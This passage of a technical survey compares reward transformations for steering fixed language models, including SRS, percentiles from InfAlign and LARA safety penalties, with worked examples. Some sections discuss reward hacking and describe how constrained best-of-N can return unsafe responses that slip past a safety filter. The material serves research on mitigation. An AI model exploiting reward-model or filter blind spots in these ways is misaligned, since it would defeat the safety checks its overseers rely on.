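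Theorem 3 describes the two extremes of α. As α approaches 0, every response's smoothed reward approaches B/2, the constant cancels, and the output distribution approaches the base model's. As α grows without limit, the smoothed reward approaches the hard threshold, and the average true reward approaches the optimum for the range. In between, the average varies continuously with α.

Corollary 1, which follows from this, is that for any true reward bounded by B, some α makes the smoothed reward better than using the true reward directly. This is slightly too strong. If there are only two responses, with true rewards 0 and B, the original reward is already optimal, and the smoothed reward does worse for every finite α because its range is narrower. The corollary holds whenever the original reward is not already optimal.

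Neither result shows that the average rises steadily with α or how large α has to be, so they don't help much with choosing it. With the cut-off at 5.499, the best of the ten responses is only 0.001 above it, so at α = 1.5 that response gets 3.38 out of a possible 6.75. Getting it close to 6.75 would take an α in the thousands. Both results also assume the exact cut-off, an exact tilt and the true reward, so they do not cover a cut-off estimated from ten samples.

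### How the implementation departs from the theory

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe two changes they make in their experiments. They clip k at 2 in the helper function for numerical stability, and they replace B with an effective bound that depends on the scores observed for each prompt. For ARGS, this bound is the smaller of B and the range of the scores (the highest minus the lowest). For controlled decoding, it is the smaller of B and 1.5 times the range.

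The clip at k = 2 applies almost all the time. With the reward strength of 1.5 used for controlled decoding, k passes 2 once the effective bound is above 0.46, which requires a score range of only 0.31. For ARGS, with a strength of 0.5, the range has to exceed 1.39. Beyond these points the cut-off is always the expectile at level 2/3, whatever B and β are, which makes it far easier to estimate from ten samples. But this cut-off is optimal for a decoder that can at most double the odds between two responses, and the reward the decoder receives allows much larger changes.

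Wang and colleagues introduced the effective bound so that SRS would not exaggerate trivial differences when all the candidates score about the same. They use a multiplier of 1.5 because complete responses tend to have a narrower range of scores than the partial responses ARGS evaluates. As a result of the effective bound, B often has no effect. They tried values of B from 5 to 15, but when the ARGS candidates span 4.5 points, all of those values give an effective bound of 4.5. The bound also depends on the number of samples. For normally distributed rewards, the range of twenty draws is on average about 21% wider than the range of ten.

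The next table shows both rules applied to the ten scores, with the values of α that Wang and colleagues chose for HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B. The ARGS calculation treats the scores as those of ten equally probable candidates.

| Original score | Controlled decoding (effective bound 6.75, α = 1.5) | ARGS (effective bound 4.5, α = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
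| 2.5 | 1.84 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| 3.5 | 4.23 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 5.27 | 3.80 |
| 5.5 | 6.56 | 4.46 |

In ARGS, the gap between the best and worst candidates shrinks slightly, from 4.5 to 4.40. It cannot grow, because the smoothed rewards lie between 0 and an effective bound no larger than the original gap. SRS instead redistributes the differences between candidates. The gap between rewards of 3 and 3.5 grows from 0.5 to 1.09, while the gap between 1 and 1.5 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.10 and the gap between 4 and 5.5 shrinks from 1.5 to 0.66. In controlled decoding, the overall gap can grow, but by less than half.

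This rules out the remedy in Wang and colleagues' political example, which was to widen the reward gap from 1 to 3. The ARGS rule limits the gap to 1, so the probability of the neutral response cannot exceed 0.23. Under the controlled decoding rule, that probability cannot exceed 0.33. The base model gives the neutral response only 10% of the time, so there is also a 35% chance that ten samples include none, in which case the effective bound is zero.

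The changes also affect how close SRS comes to the optimum. The following averages assume that the ten responses are equally likely and the only ones possible, and that the tilt is exact at the reward strength used for each decoder. The base model's average is 2.8.

| Reward given to the decoder | Average reward, controlled decoding settings | Average reward, ARGS settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward | 5.12 | 3.71 |
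| Original reward, stretched to the effective bound | 5.41 | 3.71 |
| SRS as implemented | 5.24 | 3.79 |
| Hard threshold, cut-off from k = 2 | 4.33 | 3.90 |
| Hard threshold, optimal cut-off | 5.50 | 4.04 |

With the ARGS settings, SRS does better than the original reward but gets only about a quarter of the possible improvement. With the controlled decoding settings, it does worse than stretching the original reward to the same range. Removing the clip would not fix this, since a smoothed reward with the optimal cut-off and α = 1.5 gives 5.31, still below the stretched reward's 5.41. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not hold for the method as implemented, although one set of ten scores is not enough to tell which reward works better on real prompts.

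### How sharp the transition should be

Wang and colleagues varied α with a small and a large reward bound. With the small bound, the average reward rose steadily with α, and performance stayed stable even with the hard threshold. With the large bound, the average reward rose and then declined. They attribute the decline to a large, sharp reward giving some tokens a big bonus and others nothing, which pulls the decoder far from the base model. They recommend the smoothed version because it allows a larger bound without this problem.

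The clipped cut-off may be part of the reason, because the ten-score example shows the same pattern even with an exact tilt. Replacing the smoothed reward with the hard threshold at 3.154 raises the average from 3.79 to 3.90 under the narrower ARGS bound, but lowers it from 5.24 to 4.33 under the wider one. When the bound is wide, the tilt has already removed almost everything below the cut-off, so the average depends mainly on the ranking among the top three responses, which the hard threshold erases. A higher cut-off would avoid this loss, so testing sharpness with k unclipped would help separate the two explanations.

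They also ran controlled decoding with Qwen3-8B on SHP, a public dataset of Reddit users' preferences between answers, with B = 10. The average reward was 3.10 with the original reward, 3.16 at α = 1, 3.37 at α = 2 and 3.23 at α = 3. All three values of α improved on the original, but the gain at α = 2 was more than four times the gain at α = 1.

### Comparing the cut-off with simpler choices

Wang and colleagues tested whether the threshold itself contributes anything by comparing SRS with two simpler transformations, again on SHP with Qwen3-8B. One caps the original reward at B. The other uses the same sigmoid as SRS but centres it on the samples' average score. They kept B and α the same wherever the methods share them. The base model's average reward was 2.95.

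| Reward given to the decoder | ARGS | Controlled decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward | 3.26 | 3.10 |
| Capped at B | 3.29 | 2.96 |
| Sigmoid centred on the sample mean | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| SRS | 3.40 | 3.37 |

SRS scored highest with both decoders. In ARGS, centring on the mean also produced more repetitive text than SRS, with a diversity score of 0.74 against 0.81. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cap did poorly because it treats all high-scoring responses alike. A hard threshold does this even more, so if they are right, that is also a reason for smoothing.

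The experiment comparing SRS with the mean tests two nearby cut-offs, because the mean is the expectile for k = 1 and the clip keeps SRS at k = 2 or below. For the ten scores, the mean is 2.8 and the expectile for k = 2 is 3.154, and only the two responses scoring 3 fall between them. The results suggest that a cut-off somewhat above the mean works better than the mean, by 0.10 for ARGS and 0.19 for controlled decoding. But Wang and colleagues tuned B and α for SRS and did not retune them for the mean. They also tested only one dataset and one language model, and did not try the cut-off given by Theorem 1 for the bounds they used, which would usually be much higher.

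## Choosing among other transformations of a single reward

SRS is one of several ways to reshape a reward, and most of the alternatives are simpler. Researchers developed nearly all of them for training, where the transformed reward guides updates to the model's weights. Wang, Lin and colleagues, who proposed SRS, argue that such methods do not transfer directly to a fixed model because they use rewards for complete responses from both the base model and the trained one. That argument is too strict for the six transformations below, which need only the response's own score and the scores of some reference responses, usually from the base model. Controlled decoding already collects ten scored base-model responses for every prompt in its training data.

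| Transformation | New reward | Information needed | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Min-max scaling | B × (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | Lowest and highest sampled scores | Give every prompt the same range |
| Standardising | (r − μ) / s | Mean μ and standard deviation s of the sampled scores | Give every prompt the same spread |
| Centring | r − r_ref | Score r_ref of a reference response, or an average of several | Remove the arbitrary zero point |
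| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref) | A reference score that counts as good | Stop rewarding improvements on a good response |
| Bounded sigmoid | Average of σ(r − r_ref) over the references | One or more reference responses | Limit the reward at both ends |
| Percentile | Share of base-model samples that score lower, counting ties as half | Many base-model samples | Keep the ranking and discard the scale |

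### One set of scores with an outlier

The next table uses the ten scores from the previous section, with the best response again overrated at 10 instead of 5.5. The scores are 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5, 4 and 10. The log-sigmoid uses the sample's 85th percentile, which is 4, as its reference. The bounded sigmoid uses all ten scores as references.

The transformed values have different scales, but an operator can always offset this by changing the strength. The last two columns therefore use a separate strength for each transformation, chosen so that the tilt multiplies the odds of the response scoring 4 over the response scoring 1 by ten. They show how much the tilt then multiplies the odds of the top response over the response scoring 4.

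| Transformation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Top response scored 5.5 | Top response scored 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
| Min-max, B = 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
| Standardised | −0.93 | −0.52 | −0.10 | 0.31 | 2.80 | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
| Centred on the mean | −2.25 | −1.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 6.75 | 3.2-fold | 100-fold |
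| Log-sigmoid | −3.05 | −2.13 | −1.31 | −0.69 | −0.002 | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Bounded sigmoid | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 2.1-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Percentile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |

On a single prompt, min-max scaling, standardising and centring only shift the rewards' zero point and change the steering strength, so they preserve the relative gaps between the highest rewards, including any mistaken ones.

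The log-sigmoid and the bounded sigmoid compress high rewards, so the scoring error has much less effect. The percentile removes the effect completely because it depends only on the order of the responses. It also doesn't reflect how much better the top response is than the runner-up, which loses useful information whenever the high score is correct.

The bounded sigmoid is a smoothed percentile. The percentile counts a full win over every sample with a lower score, while the sigmoid counts a partial win that depends on the gap between the scores. As the sigmoid gets steeper, it approaches the percentile. The two agree on ties at any steepness, since σ(0) is one half.

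### Min-max scaling, standardising and centring

At a fixed strength, the outlier does more damage under min-max scaling and standardising than the last two columns show. It doubles the range from 4.5 to 9 and nearly doubles the standard deviation, from 1.25 to 2.41. The transformed gap between the responses scoring 3 and 4 is therefore about half what it would be without the outlier, so the decoder steers less among the nine responses whose scores are sound. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest this compression explains their uneven results with min-max scaling.

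They tried min-max scaling and standardising at decoding time, with ten samples, in seven combinations of dataset, language model and decoder. Compared with steering with the original reward, min-max scaling gave a higher average reward in four of the seven, and standardising gave a lower one in all seven. With controlled decoding and Qwen3-8B on SHP, standardising scored 2.65, below even the unsteered model's 2.95.

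Standardising's poor results are more likely due to tuning than to the lack of a bound, which Wang, Lin and colleagues blame. The original reward has no bound either, and it did better. Ten standardised scores also cannot span more than √20, or about 4.5, if the same ten scores supply the mean and standard deviation. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose the reward strength for the original reward and could adjust min-max scaling through B, but standardising has no such parameter. It steers too weakly when the scores vary widely and too strongly when they barely differ.

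Min-max scaling does much better in training. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They compared each trained model with the model before PPO on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions, using another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge and adjusting for response length. The trained model won 0.1% of comparisons with the original reward, 0.03% with standardised rewards and 67.0% with min-max scaling.

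However, Fu and colleagues computed the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation over the course of training, not separately for each prompt, so both methods came close to changing the reward strength by the same amount for all prompts. Min-max scaling compressed the rewards into a range of one unit, which gave the KL penalty more relative weight. In a separate test, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the reward model's score and improved the win rate. Much of min-max scaling's success may therefore come from milder optimisation, which a decoder can achieve by lowering the reward strength.

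Wang, Nagpal and colleagues found that centring the reward alone during training left performance unchanged, as expected for a constant shift. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than the original reward. Centring matters because it sets the reward value around which a nonlinear function bends.

### Levelling off above a reference

The log-sigmoid comes from a definition of success. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. They then aim for the base model's own distribution, restricted to good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target is proportional to

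π_base(y|x) × P(good | x, y).

A tilt at strength 1 reaches this target only if the reward is log P(good | x, y), which is log σ(r − r_ref) under the Bradley–Terry model. At other strengths, the tilt raises P(good | x, y) to the power 1/β.

This reward rises almost one for one with the original score when that score is well below the reference, and flattens quickly above it. In the earlier example of two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the tilt at strength 1 now multiplies the odds in favor of the better response by 1.01 instead of 10.

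The derivation also gives a simple way to sample exactly from the tilted distribution at strength 1 while keeping the model fixed. An operator can draw responses from the base model, accept each with probability σ(r − r_ref), and stop at the first one accepted. For the ten scores with the outlier, this takes 3.4 draws on average.

The reference sets the score that counts as good enough. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variants of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used the 85th percentile of the base model's scores. They estimated it by drawing 64 responses per prompt and assuming the scores were normally distributed. Under that assumption, an outlier can still distort the reference. For the ten scores, the outlier raises the estimate from 4.1 to 5.7, above every ordinary response, and increases the top response's advantage in the last column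 of the table from 2.0-fold to 4.6-fold. Taking the percentile directly from the sorted scores avoids this.

In their training experiments, the log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the original reward at every KL divergence they compared. It also reduced two habits that the reward model scored too highly: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional.

Fu and colleagues had less success with the log-sigmoid. The model they trained on it won 47.6% of comparisons, slightly worse than before PPO, while the model trained on the bounded sigmoid won 70.8%. They argue that a reward should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower one, whereas the bounded sigmoid has both. Each term in the bounded sigmoid is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the response to one of the references.

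The experiment's reward strength complicates the comparison. The KL coefficient was 0.005, which corresponds to a strength of 200. At that strength, the log-sigmoid multiplies the odds of the 99.9% response over the 99% response by about 6, so it has not really levelled off. The bounded sigmoid could change odds by a factor of up to e^200, so the experiment does not test a tight cap on range. At strength 1, the bounded sigmoid could change odds by at most a factor of 2.7, so a decoder would usually have to multiply it by some B to have much effect.

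Much of the argument for the two principles concerns training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and large rewards make the critic's targets vary more. ARGS has no such network. The concern about varying targets applies better to controlled decoding, which trains its prediction network on squared error. The second principle puts the steepest part of the curve at the reference because the model starts there and needs a strong signal to learn from, but a fixed model has no starting phase. The results with GRPO may be a better guide to ARGS, because GRPO also has no critic. With GRPO, the bounded sigmoid finished with a win rate of about 0.62 on Llama3.1-8B, compared with 0.52 for the original reward, but on Qwen3-4B-Base it finished with 0.81, compared with 0.84.

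The preference probabilities implied by the reward model tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgements up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score only 1.4 above the reference. Beyond that, the relationship weakened. This finding is about the reward model itself, so it applies to any decoder. The model was small and about 70% accurate, so the relationship may hold at higher probabilities for a better one, but an operator can run the same check.

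Fu and colleagues also found that one reference response worked about as well as ten. This is less likely to hold at decoding time, because training averages over thousands of prompts, while a decoder has to rely on whatever reference it drew for each prompt. With a single reference, the bounded sigmoid separates responses scoring 3 and 4 by 0.23 if the reference scores 4, but by only 0.07 if it scores 1.

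### Percentiles and InfAlign

The percentile has the most developed theory, but that theory comes from work on a different problem. Developers often train a model and then run a procedure such as best-of-N on its output. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked how to train the model when that procedure is known. They maximise the probability that the trained model beats the base model after both have gone through the procedure, minus β times the KL divergence between the two models before the procedure is applied.

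Their first result is that, for any such procedure, solving the usual objective with a suitable transformed reward also solves this one. If π* is the optimal distribution for this objective, tilting the base model by the reward β log(π*/π_base) gives back π*. This proves that a suitable reward exists, but constructing it this way requires already knowing π*.

A second, more useful result is that the transformed reward of a response is the rate at which the final win rate rises as the model gives that response more probability, measured at the optimum. The reward and the optimal distribution therefore depend on each other. Solving for both by alternating between them would require sums over all possible responses, and Balashankar and colleagues have no guarantee that this would reach the optimum.

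The circularity disappears when there is no further procedure. The win rate is then the average percentile of the model's responses among base-model responses. Giving a response more probability raises the win rate in proportion to its percentile, so the percentile is the optimal reward. For other procedures, there is a practical method called calibrate-and-transform.

1. Calibrate: draw K responses from the base model for each training prompt (they use K = 100), score them, and replace each reward with its percentile u among them.
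2. Transform: apply a function Φ(u) chosen for the later procedure.
3. Train the language model with PPO on Φ(u), with the usual KL penalty.

The choice of Φ does not require a language model. If no two responses tie and each has a small probability, the percentiles of base-model responses are uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the model or reward. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore compute win rates and KL divergences for candidate functions by numerical integration. For best-of-N, the optimal Φ has slope

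N² × F(u)^(N−1) × u^(N−1),

where F(u) is the probability that the trained model's response has a percentile of at most u. The slope is almost zero at low percentiles, because best-of-N rarely returns those responses, and rises to 16 at the top when N = 4. In worst-of-N, an attacker draws N responses and uses the most harmful one. The same formula applies with 1 − F(u) and 1 − u in place of F(u) and u, so the slope is steepest at the bottom.

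Simple exponentials come close to these optimal functions: e^(5u) for best-of-2, e^(10u) for best-of-4, −e^(−5u) for worst-of-2 and −e^(−10u) for worst-of-4. In experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, with a larger model as judge, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarising Reddit posts than with the best competing training method. Worst-of-4 win rates for harmlessness were up to 5% higher.

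*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibrate-and-transform applies only when the inference-time procedure is similar to best-of-N, there is a single reward, and the goal is win rate. However, Balashankar and colleagues also reported gains when the inference-time procedure redraws responses until one passes a reward threshold, with at most 32 attempts.

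### What a fixed model can use from InfAlign

The calibration step also works for a fixed model, since it needs only scored samples from that model. If there is no later selection, the percentile is the right reward for maximising win rate under a KL penalty. This result is about distributions, so it holds whether training or decoding produces them.

The exponentials are useful at decoding time only if a second selection follows the steering, such as when an operator draws four responses from a controlled decoder and keeps the best. Without that second selection, e^(10u) removes most of the percentile's protection. In the ten-score example, with the strength set as before, e^(10u) multiplies the odds of the top response over the runner-up by 52.

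Percentiles also let an operator predict the effect of a given strength. With uniform percentiles and an exact tilt at strength s, the win rate over the base model is

1/(1 − e^(−s)) − 1/s,

whatever the prompt or reward model. Strengths of 1, 5 and 10 give win rates of 58%, 81% and 90%, at KL divergences of 0.04, 0.65 and 1.30 nats. The reward model is the judge of these wins, so the formula does not predict how often people would prefer the steered response.

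The number of samples limits how well this works. Balashankar and colleagues give a bound which implies that, with K = 100 samples, all estimated percentiles are within 0.14 of their true values with 95% probability. With ten samples, the bound is 0.43. An individual percentile is usually more accurate, and its standard error at the median is 0.16 with ten samples. However, ten samples are too few to separate responses within the base model's top few per cent. Controlled decoding can do the extra sampling offline. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that calibration took 29% of their total training time.

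A drawback of discarding the scale is that the decoder can steer as hard on noise as on real differences. If ten responses are almost equally good, their percentiles still run from 0.05 to 0.95. Min-max scaling and standardising have the same weakness. The log-sigmoid and the bounded sigmoid keep small gaps small because they preserve the Bradley–Terry scale.

Balashankar and colleagues also present calibration as a defence against reward hacking. They added a stock phrase to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated reward model picked the preferred response more often than the uncalibrated model did. But converting rewards to exact percentiles never changes which of two responses to a prompt scores higher, so the improvement must come from how they trained or estimated the calibrated model.

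### What speaks for each choice

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested the sigmoid centred on the sample mean, which is closely related to the bounded sigmoid, on a fixed model. It did better than the original reward but worse than SRS. The single-reward evidence for the log-sigmoid and the percentile comes from training, so the case for using them at decoding time depends mainly on their formulas and on what an operator knows about the reward model.

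The original reward remains the best choice when the reward model is accurate, a given difference in reward means the same thing on every prompt, and the operator can tune the strength. Centring it adds no benefit. Min-max scaling suits an operator who wants a fixed range on every prompt and has only a few samples, as long as extreme scores are rare. Standardising has few advantages at decoding time, although nobody has tested it fairly, with a strength tuned specifically for it.

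The log-sigmoid suits tasks where a response can be recognisably "good enough", such as a safe refusal, and where avoiding bad responses matters more than finding the best one. It keeps lowering the reward as responses get worse, so it relies on the reward model's low scores being accurate. If an operator distrusts both high and low scores, the bounded sigmoid is a better choice, with several references and a scale B chosen for the decoder. SRS uses a similar curve but centres it higher, at an estimated cut-off.

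Percentiles are the natural choice when the reward model ranks responses well but its scale varies from prompt to prompt. They need more samples than the other transformations, and they work best on prompts where the base model's responses differ in quality.

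## Adding a safety limit or a second preference

The transformations in the previous section reshape a single score. If harm has a separate score c, the operator can use the combined reward r − λc but must choose λ. With Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a method by Chittepu and colleagues, the operator instead sets a limit on average harm, and LARA computes λ from it.

### From a limit to a penalty

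LARA needs a cost model c(x,y), which scores how harmful a response is. It learns from comparisons, like a reward model, but each comparison records which response is more harmful. The operator sets a limit τ on the expected cost. The problem is then to

maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_base) subject to E[c] ≤ τ,

where the averages run over prompts as well as responses.

The standard approach is to put a price on exceeding the limit. For a price λ ≥ 0, subtract λ(E[c] − τ) from the objective. This leaves the usual objective with reward r − λc, plus a constant λτ. The best distribution is therefore the base model tilted by r − λc, and the value it achieves is

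g(λ) = λτ + β E_x[log E_base[exp((r − λc)/β)]],

where E_base averages over the base model's responses to a prompt and E_x averages over prompts. This is the dual function, and it has only one unknown, λ. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) had already used a closed-form dual of this kind to train models under safety constraints.

The slope of g is τ − A(λ), where A(λ) is the expected cost under the tilt. Raising λ moves probability from high-cost responses to low-cost ones, at the rate

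A′(λ) = −(1/β) × (variance of the cost under the tilt, averaged over prompts).

Variance is never negative, so the expected cost never rises with λ. Binary search can therefore find the λ* at which A(λ*) = τ, which also minimizes g.

The tilt at λ* solves the original problem because it maximises E[r] − λ*E[c] − β KL over all distributions and its expected cost is exactly τ. If another distribution within the limit had a higher E[r] − β KL, it would also have a higher value of this penalised objective, which the tilt already maximises. If the expected cost is already within the limit at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. If it stays above τ however large λ becomes, the base model cannot meet the limit.

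### The procedure and a small example

LARA estimates λ* from a calibration set.

1. Draw K responses from the base model for each of n prompts, and score them with both models.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), normalise the weights within each prompt, and compute the average cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost exceeds τ and lower it otherwise, halving the search interval each time.
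4. Give the decoder r − λc as its reward.

To allow for differences between calibration prompts and real ones, Chittepu and colleagues repeat the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the calibration set and use the 97.5th percentile of the results. This takes about two minutes because every search reuses the same scored responses.

Suppose the base model can answer a risky question in three ways. It gives a detailed but harmful answer with probability 0.4 (reward 2, cost 3), a careful answer with probability 0.4 (reward 1, cost 1) and a refusal with probability 0.2 (reward 0, cost 0). Let β = 1 and τ = 1. The search between 0 and 2 starts at λ = 1, where the expected cost is 1.13. This is above τ, so λ has to rise. At λ = 1.5 the expected cost is 0.72, which is below τ, so λ has to fall. The search converges to λ = 1.129.

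| λ | Harmful answer | Careful answer | Refusal | Expected reward | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 1.65 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.13 |
| 1.129 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

### What the sample-size guarantee is worth

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated λ (Theorem 3). It assumes that rewards lie between −R and R, that costs lie between −C and C, that λ* lies inside the search interval from 0 to Λ, and that the curvature of g is at least μ > 0 throughout that interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most ε/μ, where

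ε = 2C√(2 log(2(n + 1)/δ)/n) + C²Λ/(βn) + B_K,

provided that ε/μ is smaller than the distance from λ* to either end of the interval. The last term comes from using K responses per prompt instead of all possible ones:

B_K = (C/√K) × (e^(2s) + e^(4s)/2), with s = (R + ΛC)/β.

The first two terms are reasonable. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the first is 0.21C, and the second is at most 0.0025C when s = 5. But at s = 5, B_K contains e^20, which is about 485 million. With K = 20, B_K is about 54 million times C, although an error in the expected cost can never exceed 2C. Reducing B_K to 0.1C would take about 6 × 10^18 responses per prompt. Moderate values such as R = 2, C = 2, Λ = 1.5 and β = 1 are enough to give s = 5.

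The theorem therefore gives no assurance at any practical sample size, though the estimate may still be accurate. The proof allows for the worst case, in which the sampled weights are as small as the bounds on r and c permit. In the three-answer example, s is 8 for a search up to Λ = 2, so the bound is even worse. Yet at λ = 1.129, estimates from samples of 20 responses exceed the true expected cost by only about 0.02 on average. An operator can learn more by measuring the average cost on fresh prompts than from the theorem.

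### A limit on the average

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, so harmless prompts can offset dangerous ones. Suppose half of all prompts are the risky question above and the other half have only responses with cost 0. The expected cost on the risky question can then be 2 without exceeding the limit of 1. λ* falls from 1.129 to 0.30, and the decoder gives the harmful answer 55% of the time instead of 15%. If users later send only the risky question, the average cost doubles to 2. Taking a high percentile of λ allows for sampling error in the calibration set, but not for a shift this large.

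The limit also depends on the cost model's zero point, which is arbitrary because comparison data don't determine it, just as they don't for rewards. A limit is therefore meaningful only for one cost model, relative to the base model's expected cost. Chittepu and colleagues set τ = −4 for their Llama model and τ = 0.8 for their Qwen model because the Llama model already had a low expected cost, so the difference does not mean that one model had to be safer than the other.

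Controlling expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) instead aims to make generated responses safe with probability approaching one. Its method adds a running safety state to generation and uses a trained critic to guide decoding.

A simpler way to control individual responses is to discard any candidate that fails a safety filter and return the highest-reward candidate that passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can fail. If 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores these above every safe response, the method returns an unsafe response 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

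A test of the filter used 714 adversarial prompts, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generating responses, Llama Guard filtering them, and a separate classifier judging those that passed. With the Beaver reward model, the share of returned responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With the Skywork reward model, it fell to 6.8%, although the candidates and the filter's decisions were the same. An operator therefore has to test the filter and the reward model together. The same applies to LARA, since the reward model may favour responses whose harm the cost model underestimates.

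### Whether best-of-N keeps to the limit

Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibrated λ as an exact solution of the expected-cost problem for methods that select among complete responses, such as best-of-N, and as a heuristic for token-level decoders. But the derivation supports the claim of exactness only for methods that sample from the tilted distribution. Best-of-N doesn't sample from that distribution, and its output doesn't depend on β, although λ* does.

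The three-answer example shows how large the difference can be. At λ = 1.129, the refusal has the highest combined score, so best-of-20 returns it 99% of the time. This meets the limit, but the expected reward is only 0.01. At λ = 0.9, the careful answer scores highest, and best-of-20 returns it almost every time. The expected reward rises to 1.00, and the expected cost, also 1.00, still meets the limit.

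The error can also push the average cost above the limit. In the version with harmless prompts, λ* is 0.30, which gives the harmful answer the highest combined score. Best-of-20 returns that answer almost every time, so the average cost over both kinds of prompt is 1.5, while the limit is 1.

Soft best-of-N does match the calibration, because step 2 computes the expected cost of drawing K responses and picking one with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), which is soft best-of-N with N = K. If the operator decodes with the same N and β, a finite K causes no bias, and the only error comes from the limited calibration data.

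For ordinary best-of-N, step 2 uses the cost of the response with the highest r − λc among N instead of the weighted average. Raising λ can only switch the choice to a response with a lower cost, so this cost cannot rise with λ and binary search still works. The original procedure approaches this version as β approaches 0, so it suits best-of-N when β is small and K = N. Chittepu and colleagues do not report the β they used for calibration, but they used 20 responses in both calibration and decoding. They warn against decoding with a smaller N than the number of responses per calibration prompt.

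In their experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, best-of-20 met every limit that the base model could reach.

| Limit τ | Calibrated λ | Expected cost of best-of-20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

This is good evidence that the method works in practice, but the match isn't exact. For most of the limits that required a penalty, the expected cost was about 0.13 below the limit. Interpolating between the measured costs suggests that a λ of about 0.4 would have met the limit of −4, so the calibrated 0.605 gives up some helpfulness unnecessarily. Using the 97.5th percentile of λ probably explains part of the gap. The jump from 1.66 to 17.37 follows from the formula for A′(λ), because raising λ further has little effect once the selected responses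 all have similar costs.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also notes that a fixed λ does not guarantee safety when a decoder chooses from a finite sample. It scores best-of-N candidates with a more conservative penalty. With ten candidates from a model already fine-tuned for safety, over 90% of responses were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning under a cost limit.

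### Results on BeaverTails

Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with fine-tuning on BeaverTails, a public dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm. They started from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a public set of instructions. They calibrated on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each, which gave λ* = 0.6 for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen. They tested Llama on 1,024 prompts and scored the responses with a pair of public 7B reward and cost models from the Beaver series and with GPT-4o-mini, which rated helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10.

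When scored with the Beaver models, best-of-20 with the calibrated penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes directly on preference pairs, and about as harmless. Without a penalty, best-of-20 produced very harmful responses. With λ = 2, it lost helpfulness and became only slightly more harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall.

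The three token-level methods, ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding, were more harmless but less helpful than the supervised base model. Controlled decoding was the strongest of the three, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its prediction network. ARGS instead scores partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones, and PARGS is a variant whose reward model is trained on partial responses.

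GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe RLHF first and rated best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO. But its ratings of best-of-20 were almost the same with no safety penalty, the calibrated penalty and λ = 2.

To explain the disagreement, Chittepu and colleagues correlated the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings across all methods and values of λ. The correlation was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the Beaver models. They conclude that GPT-4o-mini conflates the two qualities, and they recommend the Beaver models for judging the trade-off.

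This explanation is plausible, but the correlations cannot establish which judge is right. Two ratings can correlate because the judge confuses them or because better methods improve both. The Beaver models also come from the research group that created BeaverTails, so they may share errors with reward and cost models trained on that dataset. Human ratings of the responses at λ = 0 and λ = 0.6 would resolve this. Without them, the results show that LARA controls a cost model's score, but give weaker evidence that it reduces harm as rated by an independent judge.

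### Requiring every goal to be met

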